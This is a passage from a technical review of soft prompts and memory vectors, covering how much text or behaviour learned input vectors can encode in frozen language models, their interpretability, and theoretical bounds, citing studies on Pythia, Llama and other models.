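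For TinyLlama, the aim was to make the chat version predict ordinary web text as well as the original. Without prompts, the chat version was worse by 0.0245. With a 64-vector prompt for each model, the gap shrank to 0.0087, but the chat model still switched to dialogue far more often than the original did.

In the pathfinding task, the model had to list the moves from A to B on a small board with obstacles, and the condition specified how many wasted and invalid moves to include. The 410-million-parameter model solved one sample board perfectly with 64 vectors, but it labeled another board unsolvable when it had a solution. With one vector, the smallest model produced correctly formatted moves that were mostly unrelated to the board.

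The chess experiments used the longest prompts. The 70-million-weight model's loss levelled off at about 0.99 with 512 vectors, while the 160-million-weight model's loss was still falling slightly at 1,024, where it reached 0.91. Even then, the larger model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the models have no significant chess ability and that the prompt drew on many unrelated mechanisms to imitate surface features such as the notation.

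### How the search affects the distance

Nordby notes that the information a soft prompt contains depends on how well the optimiser can exploit the model. The experiments used nearly the same training settings for every task, and most runs stopped before the loss had settled. In pathfinding, 64 vectors did worse than 16 in the two larger models, probably because the longer prompt needed more training.

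In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained soft prompts to make Llama models produce particular answers. With up to 3,000 training steps, the prompts needed an average of about three to six and a half vectors, depending on the questions and the model. With 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. The models were the same, so the difference in prompt length came from the search.

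A measured conditional distance is an upper limit on the true one, because a successful prompt of n vectors proves that n are enough, but a failed search does not prove that n are too few. Saturation does not give even an upper limit, because the loss can stop improving when the optimiser gets stuck. Comparisons between models are safer than absolute distances, but only if the search works equally well on each model.

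### Which next-token distributions a prompt can produce

Nordby's tasks each mix many predictions. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, instead measured how closely a prompt can make a model match one chosen set of next-token probabilities. They used GPT-2, Falcon-7B and two Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion weights. If p is the target distribution and q is the model's, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

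KL(p, q) = Σᵥ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

where v runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Wang and colleagues built their targets from random scores, which they adjusted until the distribution had a chosen entropy. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

Five soft-prompt vectors matched very low and very high target entropies well but did worse in between, where the model's distribution was usually more spread out than the target. Prompts of five real tokens did worse than soft prompts, and replacing some of the tokens with learned vectors reduced the error. Longer soft prompts showed the same overall pattern.

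Among targets with the same moderate entropy, those in which one token was much more probable than the others were easier to match. Distributions produced by a language model were also easier to match. This is unsurprising when the same model had produced them from a prompt, but the advantage remained when Wang and colleagues reassigned the probabilities to random tokens, and when they took the distributions from a different model.

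One limit on such matching is the softmax bottleneck. If h is the final activation and uᵥ is token v's row of the unembedding matrix, the token's score is uᵥ · h. For any two tokens v and w, the softmax then gives

log q(v) − log q(w) = (uᵥ − u_w) · h

In a model with a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a target distribution has 128,255 free numbers, but h has only 2,048, so the model cannot match most targets exactly. A longer prompt cannot remove this limit, because it affects the output only through h.

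For example, suppose a model has width one and its three tokens A, B and C have unembedding values 1, 0 and −1. If the final hidden state is h, their scores are h, 0 and −h. At h = 0 each token has a probability of one third, and at h = 5 token A has 99.3%. Token B's probability is 1/(1 + e^h + e^−h), which is largest at h = 0, so it can never exceed one third. No prompt can therefore produce a distribution with 80% on B and 10% on each of the others.

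This resembles the pattern that Wang and colleagues found, but they did not establish its cause. They rule out pretraining, because models with random weights gave the same rise and fall, and they suspect the transformer architecture or the softmax. In practice the bottleneck does little to stop a prompt from forcing a particular text, because greedy decoding needs only the top-ranked token to be right, and the errors were near zero for distributions concentrated on a single token.

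### Can people read a soft prompt?

If people could read a soft prompt, they could check whether it contained a hint or the whole answer. The obvious way to read one is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is closest. Lester and colleagues found that a vector's five nearest words usually had related meanings and often included the possible answers. For BoolQ, which contains many scientific questions, "science" and "technology" came up often. But the words made little sense when read as a sequence.

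Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that even a fluent reading can be false. They took 62 texts, some of them instructions for unrelated tasks and the rest random sentences, and trained prompts to solve a classification task while staying close to one of these texts. If p is a prompt of k vectors and e holds the embeddings of the chosen text, training minimised

task loss + γ · ‖p − e‖² / k

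with γ usually set to 0.01. The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights. On a film-review task, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest words overlapped 98.1% with the irrelevant text. Across most of the five tasks, the overlap was at least 94% and the relative loss of accuracy under 2%. The effect was stronger in larger models.

This is possible because many different vectors have the same nearest word. In a space with more than a thousand dimensions, a vector can change enough to alter the model's behaviour and still have the same nearest word. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) therefore proposes judging a reading by using it as an ordinary prompt and checking, for example, whether task performance stays similar. It also argues that soft prompts will not become readable unless training explicitly rewards readability.

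*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a project self-published on the web, changed the sentence around the vectors during training. It trained four vectors to make Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, reproduce its own output when its prompt contained a known instruction, such as "Be concise." In the usual position before the user's message, the vectors removed 97% of the divergence between the outputs with and without the instruction. When asked what the vectors meant, however, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite." When the vectors had been trained to produce Spanish, it described them in Spanish without stating the instruction.

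The project then trained the vectors inside short frames, including "Be ___." and "You should ___.", and varied the frame from step to step. For the conciseness prompt, this removed 99% of the divergence, and the model described the vectors as "Be concise." It described the vectors for the other prompt, in English, as "Speak in Spanish."

The project also examined the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each one into a small number of learned features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The written instruction to be concise activated 532 features in a middle layer. The ordinary soft prompt shared 5 of them. The framed one shared 36, including features for brevity and summaries, which is a clear improvement but still under 7% of the total.

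A third test used a target with no known wording, a steering vector that made the model write like a brooding literary narrator. The framed prompt copied this behaviour less well than the ordinary one. It removed 66% of the divergence, while the ordinary prompt removed 76%. The framed prompt's descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", but also "Be like a Bijagalese windjammer", which the project regards as made up. None of the steering vector's strongest features appeared in either soft prompt.

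The project calls its evidence preliminary, and it covers only one small model and three targets. Two of the targets were simple instructions that the model already understood in words. The frames also push the vectors towards meanings that fit after "Be", so the method may work less well for other behaviours. Most importantly, the project does not repeat Khashabi and colleagues' test by trying to train a framed prompt that does one thing while the model describes it as another. Until someone runs that test, a plausible description does not establish what a prompt does.

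Some independent evidence suggests that a learned vector can act like a word. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) trained a single embedding of 4,096 numbers for an invented word, "~kidmode", which made a model explain things in a childlike way. Putting "not" in front of the word brought back a technical explanation.

### Does the ability come from the model or the prompt?

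Nordby treats a behaviour that needs only one vector as natural to the model. Chen and colleagues' experiments show that this does not follow when the target is a fixed answer. They studied unlearning, the removal of particular information from a trained model, using questions about writers invented for the purpose. Some models were trained on the answers, some were trained on them and then put through one of seven unlearning procedures, and some were never trained on them.

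All of these models needed about three vectors per answer. For Llama 2, the average was 2.95 after training on the answers, 3.06 to 3.40 after unlearning, and 3.07 for the model never trained on them. The last model could not have learned the answers in training, so the prompt must have supplied the missing information. Chen and colleagues also made a model produce strings of 150 random characters from a single vector. With 94 possible characters, each string contains about 983 bits, none of which could have come from the model's training.

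Nordby's chess and pathfinding prompts were tested more stringently, on games and boards that were not in the training data. A prompt can't solve these by storing answers, though regularities it picked up in training can still help. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how much such regularities help. They trained soft prompts to make BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, complete facts such as a person's birthplace. Each kind of fact had its own prompt, trained on 800 examples and tested on different ones.

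The learned prompts retrieved 48.6% of the facts, compared with 31.1% for prompts written by people. Zhong and colleagues then trained prompts in the same way for a copy of BERT with random weights, which contained no facts. On a slightly smaller test set, these prompts retrieved 19.9% of the facts, compared with 50.8% for the real BERT. Most of the random model's correct answers came from always giving the most common answer. For questions about which continent a place is on, for example, "Antarctica" was right 72.3% of the time.

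Zhong and colleagues next removed every fact that simple statistics or a retrained random model could predict from the training examples. On the remaining 23,493, learned prompts scored 33.0% and handwritten ones 24.3%. The advantage shrank from 17.5 points to 8.7, so the learned prompts probably recovered some additional knowledge, but much less than the original comparison suggested. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the remaining facts might follow patterns that the simpler methods missed.

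The control experiment is to train the same number of vectors on a second model that cannot have the ability, using the same data and equally thorough optimisation, and then test both models on new inputs. If the second model does as well, the prompt's success is no evidence of a latent ability in the first. For factual knowledge, the best control is an otherwise identical model that never saw the facts. A model with random weights is easier to obtain, but prompts for it are harder to optimise, and it may understate what the prompt can contribute.

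For a skill such as counting, a model with random weights is a weak control because it cannot process the input properly. A better control is a competent model that lacks only that skill. Petrov and colleagues tested small transformers like this and could not teach them counting with a prefix, which suggests that supplying a procedure is much harder than supplying an answer. Nordby's paper reports no control of this kind. For chess, even a Pythia model with random weights would help show how much of the fall in loss from 2.40 to 0.91 came from the notation and the most common moves.

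## Storing a text in one input vector

Chen and colleagues made a single vector reproduce 150 random characters, so one vector can hold a text that was not in the model's training data. To find the limit, Kuratov and colleagues trained one vector to make a frozen model reproduce one particular text, and tried increasingly long texts until the model could no longer reproduce them. They repeated this on 14 models with between 130 million and 8 billion weights.

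### Training a vector for each text

The vector, which Kuratov and colleagues call a memory vector, is a soft prompt of length one. As in prompt tuning, training adjusts the vector to minimise cross-entropy, but on a single text. Training starts from a random vector and stops when the model ranks every correct token first, or after 5,000 steps.

The longest runs took 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and each new text needs its own vector and its own run. Trained compressors, which compute a vector for any text in one pass, are much faster but store far less. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes almost the same procedure, but with training on a marker after the text so that the vector also encodes where to stop.

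A model might reproduce a text because the vector contains it, because the model memorised it in training, or because much of it is easy to guess. Kuratov and colleagues used three sources of text to separate these explanations. The first was PG-19, a collection of Project Gutenberg books that was in Pythia's training data and probably in other models' too. The second was fan fiction published after October 2024, which is ordinary English but too recent for the models to have memorised. The third was words drawn at random from a list of 100,000 common ones, which memory and grammar give little help in predicting.

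They also used three measures. Decoding capacity is the greatest text length L at which teacher-forced accuracy stays above 99%:

L_max = max { L : accuracy on t₁ … t_L, given m, > 0.99 }

This measure credits the vector with tokens that the model would have predicted anyway. Token gain subtracts them:

C_tokens = (correct tokens with m) − (correct tokens without m)

Information gain is the drop in the text's total cross-entropy, in bits:

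C_H = H(text) − H(text | m)

Suppose a model alone correctly predicts 400 tokens of a 1,000-token text, with a total cross-entropy of 3,500 bits. With a vector in front of the text, it correctly predicts 995 tokens, and the cross-entropy falls to 50 bits. The text passes the 99% accuracy threshold, the token gain is 595, and the information gain is 3,450 bits.

### How long a text one vector can hold

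The table gives the decoding capacity of one vector, in tokens.

| Model | Width | Books | Fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 96 | 96 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

Memorisation explains little of this, because the models reproduced new stories as well as old books. Knowledge of English matters more. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's capacity fell by half when the text was random words, though one vector could still make it reproduce 792 tokens.

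These figures are approximate. Kuratov and colleagues tested book passages of 1,568 and 2,048 tokens but nothing in between, so the limit for the largest model could lie anywhere in that range. The 99% threshold also allows up to 15 wrong tokens in a text of 1,568, and in greedy decoding one wrong token can cause errors in the tokens that follow. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that greedy decoding can fail even when teacher-forced accuracy is 100%.

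Decoding capacity may also overstate how much a vector helps the model predict a typical text. Kuratov and colleagues describe decoding capacity and token gain as nearly identical on random words, since the model can predict almost none of them without the vector. That is true of the 3-billion-weight Llama, which has a capacity of 460 tokens and a gain of 457, but the 8-billion-weight model has a capacity of 792 and an average gain of only 623. Part of the gap may come from uncommon words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, because the later tokens are easier to guess once the first is known.

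### A limit in bits

A text's length turned out to be a poor guide to whether a vector could hold it. For each text, Kuratov and colleagues compared the total cross-entropy before and after training the vector. When the original cross-entropy was below a certain threshold, which differed between models, the vector reproduced the text perfectly. When it was above the threshold, the vector removed a roughly constant number of bits and left the rest:

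H(text | m) ≈ H(text) − C, if H(text) > C

For the 8-billion-weight Llama, C is about 4,866 bits on books. That would cover about 1,620 tokens of an easy text at 3 bits per token, or about 695 tokens of a difficult text at 7 bits per token. A text with 6,000 bits of cross-entropy would still have about 1,130 bits after training, so the model would get some of its tokens wrong.

This explains why the 8-billion-weight model can store only half as many random tokens as book tokens. Each random token uses up more of the budget, which is about the same size for both kinds of text. On random words it is 4,541 bits, with a standard deviation of 759 bits across texts.

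The rule doesn't hold equally well for every model, as the averages for books and random words show.

| Model | Token gain, books | Token gain, random | Bits gained, books | Bits gained, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 132 | 129 | 713 | 1,068 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 158 | 144 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 349 | 283 | 1,600 | 2,062 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 384 | 315 | 1,835 | 1,893 |
| OLMo-1B | 406 | 257 | 1,901 | 1,852 |
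| Llama-3.2-1B | 426 | 295 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 720 | 457 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,094 | 623 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

In the last five models, information gain differs by at most 7% between the two kinds of text, while token gain is 18% to 43% lower on random words. In the nine OPT, Pythia and Mamba models, information gain is 26% to 50% higher on random words, and token gain is only 2% to 19% lower. The limit there looks more like a fixed number of corrected tokens than a fixed number of bits. Kuratov and colleagues mention Pythia as an exception but still present the cross-entropy limit as a general result. The evidence for it is strong in the Llama family and OLMo, and weaker elsewhere.

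### 1.2 bits per component

The 8-billion-weight model has a width of 4,096, so an information gain of 4,866 bits comes to

4,866 / 4,096 ≈ 1.19 bits per component

With 16-bit numbers, the vector has 65,536 bits of raw storage, and the gain is 7.4% of that. On average, the model uses each component as if it had only two or three distinguishable values, although the format allows up to 65,536 values.

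Comparing the gain with raw storage makes sense because the same ceiling applies to both, at least for texts drawn from the model's own distribution. Let p(t) be the probability of text t without a vector, and p(t | mₜ) its probability with the best vector for it. The information gain is G(t) = log₂ [p(t | mₜ) / p(t)]. Averaging 2^G(t) over texts drawn from p cancels the p(t) in the denominator:

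Σₜ p(t) · 2^G(t) = Σₜ p(t | mₜ) ≤ Σₘ Σₜ p(t | m) = number of possible vectors

The last step holds because, for each vector m, the probabilities of all texts sum to one. There are at most 2^65,536 vectors, so the average gain cannot exceed 65,536 bits.

Measured in tokens, the same vector seems much fuller. The raw storage bound for this model is 3,862 tokens, and the token gain of 1,094 is 28% of it. The two percentages differ because the bound assumes that every token costs 16.97 bits, which is the cost of picking one of 128,256 tokens with no clues. In a book, the model already has many clues. Dividing the information gain by the token gain gives

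4,866 / 1,094 ≈ 4.45 bits per token gained

and 4.45 / 16.97 ≈ 0.26, which is exactly the factor between 28% and 7.4%. (Some of the 4,866 bits went into raising the probability of tokens that the model already ranked first, so 4.45 is slightly too high as the price of a corrected token.) On random words, each token gained costs 7.3 bits, and the percentages move closer together, to 16% and 6.9%. The percentage in bits is the better measure of how full the vector is, because the percentage in tokens treats what the model could work out from context as if the vector had supplied it.

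An earlier version of the paper described the 3-billion and 8-billion-weight Llama models as having equal theoretical capacity. The revised version lists their correct widths, 3,072 and 4,096, which give bounds of 2,897 and 3,862 tokens. The smaller model reaches 25% of its bound, not far below the larger one's 28%, but it would appear to reach only 19% if its width were taken to be 4,096.

Capacity depends on more than width. Pythia-1.4B, Mamba-1.4B and OLMo-1B all have a width of 2,048 and vocabularies of about 50,300 tokens, but on books they gain 0.39, 0.78 and 0.93 bits per component. Pythia-2.8B is wider than Pythia-1.4B but gains slightly less in total, 740 bits against 793. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that the larger Pythia models were trained too little for their size, and suggest that the share of capacity a model uses could indicate how well trained it is. They did not test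 this by following one model through its training. In the Llama family, the share of capacity used, measured in tokens, rises with model size from 22% to 28% on books, but only from 15% to 16% on random words, so most of the rise on books probably comes from better prediction of English.

A memory vector saves positions at the model's input, where one vector replaces 1,568 word embeddings, but it doesn't save disk space. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 8,192 bytes, while the 1,568-token text it encodes is only about 0.8 times as large. On the same books, the ordinary compression program zlib shrinks the text by a factor of 2.3, and arithmetic coding with Pythia-160M's predictions shrinks it by a factor of 6.8.

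### Several vectors

Using more than 20 vectors helped little in prompts for classification tasks, probably because the tasks needed so little information. A long text can use all the vectors' capacity, so it is a better test of how capacity grows with the number of vectors.

Kuratov and colleagues trained 1 to 16 vectors for Llama-3.2-1B and 1 to 32 for Pythia-160M. In both models, capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, whether measured in tokens or bits. This is consistent with *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026), which proves that the maximum output length a prompt can produce grows linearly with the number of prompt vectors.

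| Model | Vectors | Longest text | Tokens per vector | One vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 7,168 | 448 | 512 |
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 2,016 | 63 | 80 |

One input vector can store 512 tokens of text for Llama-3.2-1B, so 16 vectors would store 8,192 if capacity grew in proportion. The measured capacity was 7,168 tokens, which is 12.5% less. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that either the training was inefficient or the model has trouble using so many vectors, but their experiment cannot show which. Training 16 vectors means adjusting 32,768 numbers together to reduce a loss summed over thousands of tokens.

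Pythia-160M fell short for a simpler reason. Its context window, the largest number of positions it can process, is 2,048. The 32 vectors and 2,016 tokens fill it exactly, so the experiment could not have measured a larger capacity.

Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that all of *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, could fit in 128 vectors for Llama-3.1-8B and 256 for Llama-3.2-1B. The estimate for Llama-3.2-1B is optimistic, because at the 448 tokens per vector they measured with 16 vectors, 256 vectors would hold only 114,688 tokens. The estimate for Llama-3.1-8B has more margin, since it requires only 938 tokens per vector, but the paper reports no experiment with several vectors on that model.

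### A model without attention

Mamba is a family of language models that have no attention. Each layer keeps a fixed-size state and updates it with every new token. Later positions cannot look back at the memory vector directly, so they can use only the information from it that remains in the state.

Storing hundreds of tokens in one input vector does not depend on attention. Mamba-1.4B, which has no attention layers, reproduced texts of 512 tokens from one vector, as many as Llama-3.2-1B. The smaller Mamba models reproduced 256, 128 and 32 tokens. Information gain per component rose steadily with size in Mamba, from 0.48 to 0.78 bits, but fell with size in Pythia.

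### Producing the whole text at once

In these experiments, the model predicted each token with the correct earlier tokens as input. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, made frozen models produce hundreds of correct tokens in a single forward pass with no text in the input.

They trained two vectors, e and m, and gave the model the sequence

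[e, m, m, …, m]

with N − 1 copies of m for a text of N tokens. Training pushes the prediction at position i towards the i-th token of the text. The attention mask is the usual one, so the prediction at position 5 depends on e and four copies of m. The model outputs every token at the same time and never feeds one back in.

When Mezentsev and Oseledets filled every input position with copies of one trained vector, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced one-token texts perfectly but got 45% of the tokens right for texts of two tokens, 17% for four and 1% for 256. With two vectors, e followed by copies of m, it reproduced 256 tokens almost perfectly.

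The attention formula explains why one vector fails. If every position holds the same vector x, an attention head's output at position i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ x W_V W_O = x W_V W_O

because the weights aᵢⱼ sum to one. Llama models encode position only in the queries and keys, which affect the weights but not the values. Every position therefore receives the same result. The feed-forward block also treats identical inputs identically, so the positions are still equal after the first layer, and by the same argument after every later one. The model has to make the same prediction everywhere. If two tokens of a text differ, it can get only one of them right, apart from rounding errors, and the measured 45% is close to that.

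Putting a different vector first breaks the symmetry. At position i, a head now mixes the value from e with the value from i − 1 copies of m, and the share of e depends on the number of copies and the distance to e. Different positions get different mixtures, which later layers can turn into different tokens. Language models also often direct a large share of attention to the first position whatever it contains, and Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that the model may need a separate vector there to absorb it. This may also be true, but the symmetry alone rules out a single vector.

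The second vector doesn't have to carry information about the text. Mezentsev and Oseledets took 256 book passages of 256 tokens each and trained one m for all of them, with a separate e for each passage. With the best of ten random starts for each passage, accuracy was still 100%. Sharing e and giving each passage its own m gave 99%. Averaged over all starts, accuracy fell to 83% with a shared m and 86% with a shared e, so sharing makes a good solution harder to find.

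The next table compares the longest book passages that reached about 99% accuracy in one pass with the lengths Kuratov and colleagues reached under teacher forcing. The one-pass figures come from the paper's preprint.

| Model | One pass, own e and shared m | One pass, own e and own m | Teacher forcing, one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 181 | 362 | 512 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
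| Llama-3.1-8B | 362 | 724 | 1,568 |

Giving each text its own second vector, instead of a shared one, doubled the length of text that all three models could reproduce. That fits linear scaling, but training was also easier without sharing, and the tested lengths were about 40% apart, so the measurement is coarse. With one vector specific to each text, one-pass generation reproduced 23% to 35% of the length reached under teacher forcing. Mezentsev and Oseledets report an average difference of about a factor of two between the two methods across all their models and texts.

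Some loss is expected, because the vectors must now supply information the model could otherwise have inferred from the correct earlier tokens. The cross-entropy limit doesn't apply here either. Passages the Llama models generated themselves were no easier to store than passages from real books, even though a model predicts its own output better. Random words were still harder to store, with lengths of 256, 362 and 512 for the three models when both vectors were specific to the text. Mezentsev and Oseledets conclude that the method uses only part of what the models have learned about language.

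One-pass generation produced text 279 times faster on average than decoding token by token. That figure excludes the search for the vectors, which took up to 5,000 training steps per text. Mezentsev and Oseledets say the method has no immediate practical use.

### Many vectors for the same text

A practical system would need a network that computes the vector directly from a text, and such a network is easier to train if similar texts have similar vectors. Kuratov and colleagues used Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B to train many vectors for the same 64-token passages from different random starts. Every vector reproduced its passage perfectly, but two vectors for the same passage were often no more alike than vectors for different passages. The straight line between two vectors for the same passage always passed through vectors that made errors.

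This scatter is to be expected, given the low use of storage. If a 65,536-bit vector can select among only about 2^4,866 texts, each text has on average 2^60,670 vectors, so searches for the same text from different starting points will usually end at different vectors.

The one-pass vectors are arranged more regularly. Mezentsev and Oseledets could connect solutions for the same text with gently curved paths along which the model still reproduced the text, although straight lines failed here too. The curved paths were at most 1.2 times as long as the straight lines. Vectors for the same text were almost always closer to each other than to vectors for other texts.

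They then had a model write ten different continuations of each of 50 book passages, and trained vectors for the continuations alone. Vectors for continuations of the same passage were closer together than vectors for continuations of different passages, even when the continuations were equally similar in wording or meaning. The vectors therefore contain some information about what could have come before the text, although they weren't trained to. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) builds on this work and proposes training a separate network to predict the two vectors from the preceding text, so that a frozen model could turn them into a whole answer in one pass.

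## An upper bound on the outputs a prompt of given length can produce

Kuratov and colleagues' limits mark where their searches failed, which doesn't prove that no suitable vector exists. Proving that takes a mathematical argument, which Maxime Meyer, Mario Michelessa and two co-workers give in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* Their argument uses only the number of vectors in the prompt, the model's width and vocabulary size, and the range and precision of its vectors.

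### Accessible sequences

Greedy decoding always produces the same text from the same prompt. The space of all prompts of m vectors therefore divides into regions, one for each n-token text the model can produce. Each region contains all the prompts that produce its text.

The team calls a text accessible with m vectors if its region contains a ball of prompts with radius ε/2. Here ε is the model's precision, the distance below which it cannot distinguish two prompts. This definition excludes a text that only one infinitely precise vector could produce, since no computer could store that vector.

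A model that samples its tokens at random can sometimes produce an inaccessible text, but the probability of that text is at most one half, because at some step the required token is not the most probable one. The paper extends this limit to beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and chooses among them at the end. That seems to be a mistake, because beam search can produce, with probability one, a text that greedy decoding misses.

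### Counting the prompts a model can tell apart

The proof also uses the embedding radius r, the largest size a component can have in either direction. If the distance between two prompts is the largest difference in any one component, a "ball" is a cube, and the argument needs only volumes:

1. A prompt of m vectors has d·m components, each between −r and r. It is a point in a cube with d·m dimensions and sides of length 2r.
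2. Each accessible text has a prompt whose neighbours within ε/2 all produce the same text. These neighbours fill a small cube with sides of length ε.
3. The small cubes of two different texts cannot overlap, because a prompt in the overlap would have to produce both texts.
4. The centre of each small cube lies inside the large one, so a small cube sticks out by at most ε/2 on any side. All of them fit into a cube with sides of length 2r + ε.
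5. That cube has a volume of (2r + ε)^(dm), and each small cube takes up ε^(dm) of it. The number of accessible texts is therefore at most

((2r + ε) / ε)^(dm) = (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

The packing number of a space is the largest number of such balls that can have their centres in it without overlapping. The proof does not rely on attention or training, so it covers any deterministic model with bounded inputs and finite precision. The team expects that it may extend to models such as Mamba, but the internal states of these models can grow without limit, which complicates the analysis.

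### The length threshold

Setting the number of accessible texts equal to |V|^n, the number of possible texts of length n, gives the threshold beyond which some texts are out of reach:

n* = m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln|V|

This is the raw storage bound with log₂(1 + 2r/ε) as the number of bits per component. Beyond the threshold, the accessible share of all texts is at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) / |V|^n = |V|^−(n − n*)

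Each token past the threshold divides the maximum share of accessible texts by the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, at most one text in 50,304 is accessible one token past the threshold, and at most one in 2.5 billion is accessible two tokens past.

In an invented model with a width of 2, a radius of 3.5, a precision of 1 and a vocabulary of four tokens, each component has 1 + 7 = 8 distinguishable values. One vector can therefore produce at most 8² = 64 texts, and two vectors at most 8⁴ = 4,096. There are 4³ = 64 texts of three tokens and 4⁶ = 4,096 texts of six, so the thresholds are three tokens for one vector and six for two.

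| Length of text | Possible texts | Accessible with one vector, at most | Accessible with two vectors, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 256 | 25% | 100% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 6.3% | 100% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1.6% | 100% |
| 7 | 16,384 | 0.4% | 25% |

These are upper bounds, and all 64 prompts might lead to the same text, in which case the model could produce only one. The theorem rules out growth faster than linear in the number of vectors, but it doesn't guarantee that a longer prompt helps. It also doesn't set a maximum length for every text, because a model that gets stuck repeating one token can produce that repetition at any length.

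### Testing the bound with trained vectors

The team tested the bound by training a separate soft prompt for each text, as Kuratov and colleagues had done. They used eleven models from the Pythia, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, with 160 million to 3 billion weights, and trained prompts of one to five vectors for 3,000 steps. For each combination of text length and number of vectors, they took 20 target strings, either passages from PG-19 books or random tokens. They counted an attempt as a success only if greedy decoding reproduced every token.

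For a given number of vectors, most attempts succeeded up to a certain output length, beyond which the success rate fell quickly. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to find the length at which half the attempts succeeded. In the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, this length grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, and a straight line explained 99.9% of the variation for books and 99.5% for random tokens. The success rates of the Llama and Gemma models fell less regularly, but the length at which half the attempts succeeded still grew roughly linearly. For Pythia-1B, the slope was 137 tokens per vector, according to the team's conference slides for *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*

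For Pythia-1B, with d = 2,048, r = 65.68, ε = 2⁻¹⁰ and 50,304 tokens, the formula gives a much higher bound of 2,234 tokens per vector. At 137 tokens, the theorem still allows every text to be accessible, so it doesn't predict the fall in success that the team observed there. The predicted exponential decay would begin only at 2,234 tokens and would be far too steep to trace with 20 strings per length. The straight lines are consistent with the theorem, but the experiment doesn't confirm the predicted decay.

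The next table gives the bound for one vector, calculated from the team's measured constants. It also gives the team's ratios of bound to measurement on book passages. The refined bound accounts for the uneven shape of the space that activations occupy and the uneven size of the regions.

| Model | Simple bound, tokens per vector | Simple bound ÷ measurement | Refined bound ÷ measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
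| Pythia-160M | 836 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,100 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,234 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 1,003 | 14.1 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,630 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,974 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 513 | 11.5 | 8.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, the bound is tight to within a factor of less than 10. The simple bound is that tight only for the three Pythia models, and even the refined bound is off by more than a factor of 10 for the larger Qwen model and for Llama.

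The ratios also depend on how well the search worked. Llama's ratio of 14.3 corresponds to a measured slope of about 138 tokens per vector, but Kuratov and colleagues stored 512 tokens in one vector of the same model, using longer training and a looser success criterion. Their figure would lower the ratio to about 4, so much of the gap for Llama may come from the search or the success criterion and not from the bound.

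Book passages are also not ideal for testing the bound, because the threshold applies to texts drawn uniformly from all possible token strings. Under the theorem, many book passages could remain accessible well past that threshold, so measuring on books makes the bound look tighter than it is.

The two figures for Pythia-1B show how much this can matter. A ratio of 7.8 implies 288 tokens per vector on books. The slide lists 137, about half as many, without labeling the kind of text. If 137 is the slope for random tokens, the simple bound is 16 times too high for them.

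### Activation components and output tokens

An independent measurement on random tokens supports that reading. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, trained changes to the activations at the first a positions of a random text, just after the embedding layer, and measured how long a random continuation these changes could fix. If only a fraction f of the components at each position may change, the maximum length is

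t_max = κ · f · a

where κ is the number of output tokens that one full position controls. The length grows in proportion to the total number of adjustable components, whether these come from more positions or from a larger share of each one.

An earlier version of the paper, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), lists κ = 128.4 for Pythia-1.4B, which has the same width as Pythia-1B. This value is close to the 137 on the slide and to the 139 tokens of random words that Kuratov and colleagues stored in one vector of Pythia-1.4B. At this width, each output token takes about 16 components.

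Fort then converts both sides into bits. With b bits per component, the number of input bits needed to fix one output bit is

χ = d · b / (κ · log₂|V|)

For Pythia-1.4B with 16-bit numbers, χ is 32,768 / (128.4 × 15.6), or about 16. Fort reports values between roughly 16 and 25 across model sizes and families and describes them as remarkably stable, although the 2023 version also lists the model Phi-1 at 49. Because χ is the raw storage bound divided by the measured length, it can be compared with the ratios in the table. It suggests that, for random tokens, counting prompts overestimates what a vector can do by a factor of 16 or more.

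### Where the bound is loose

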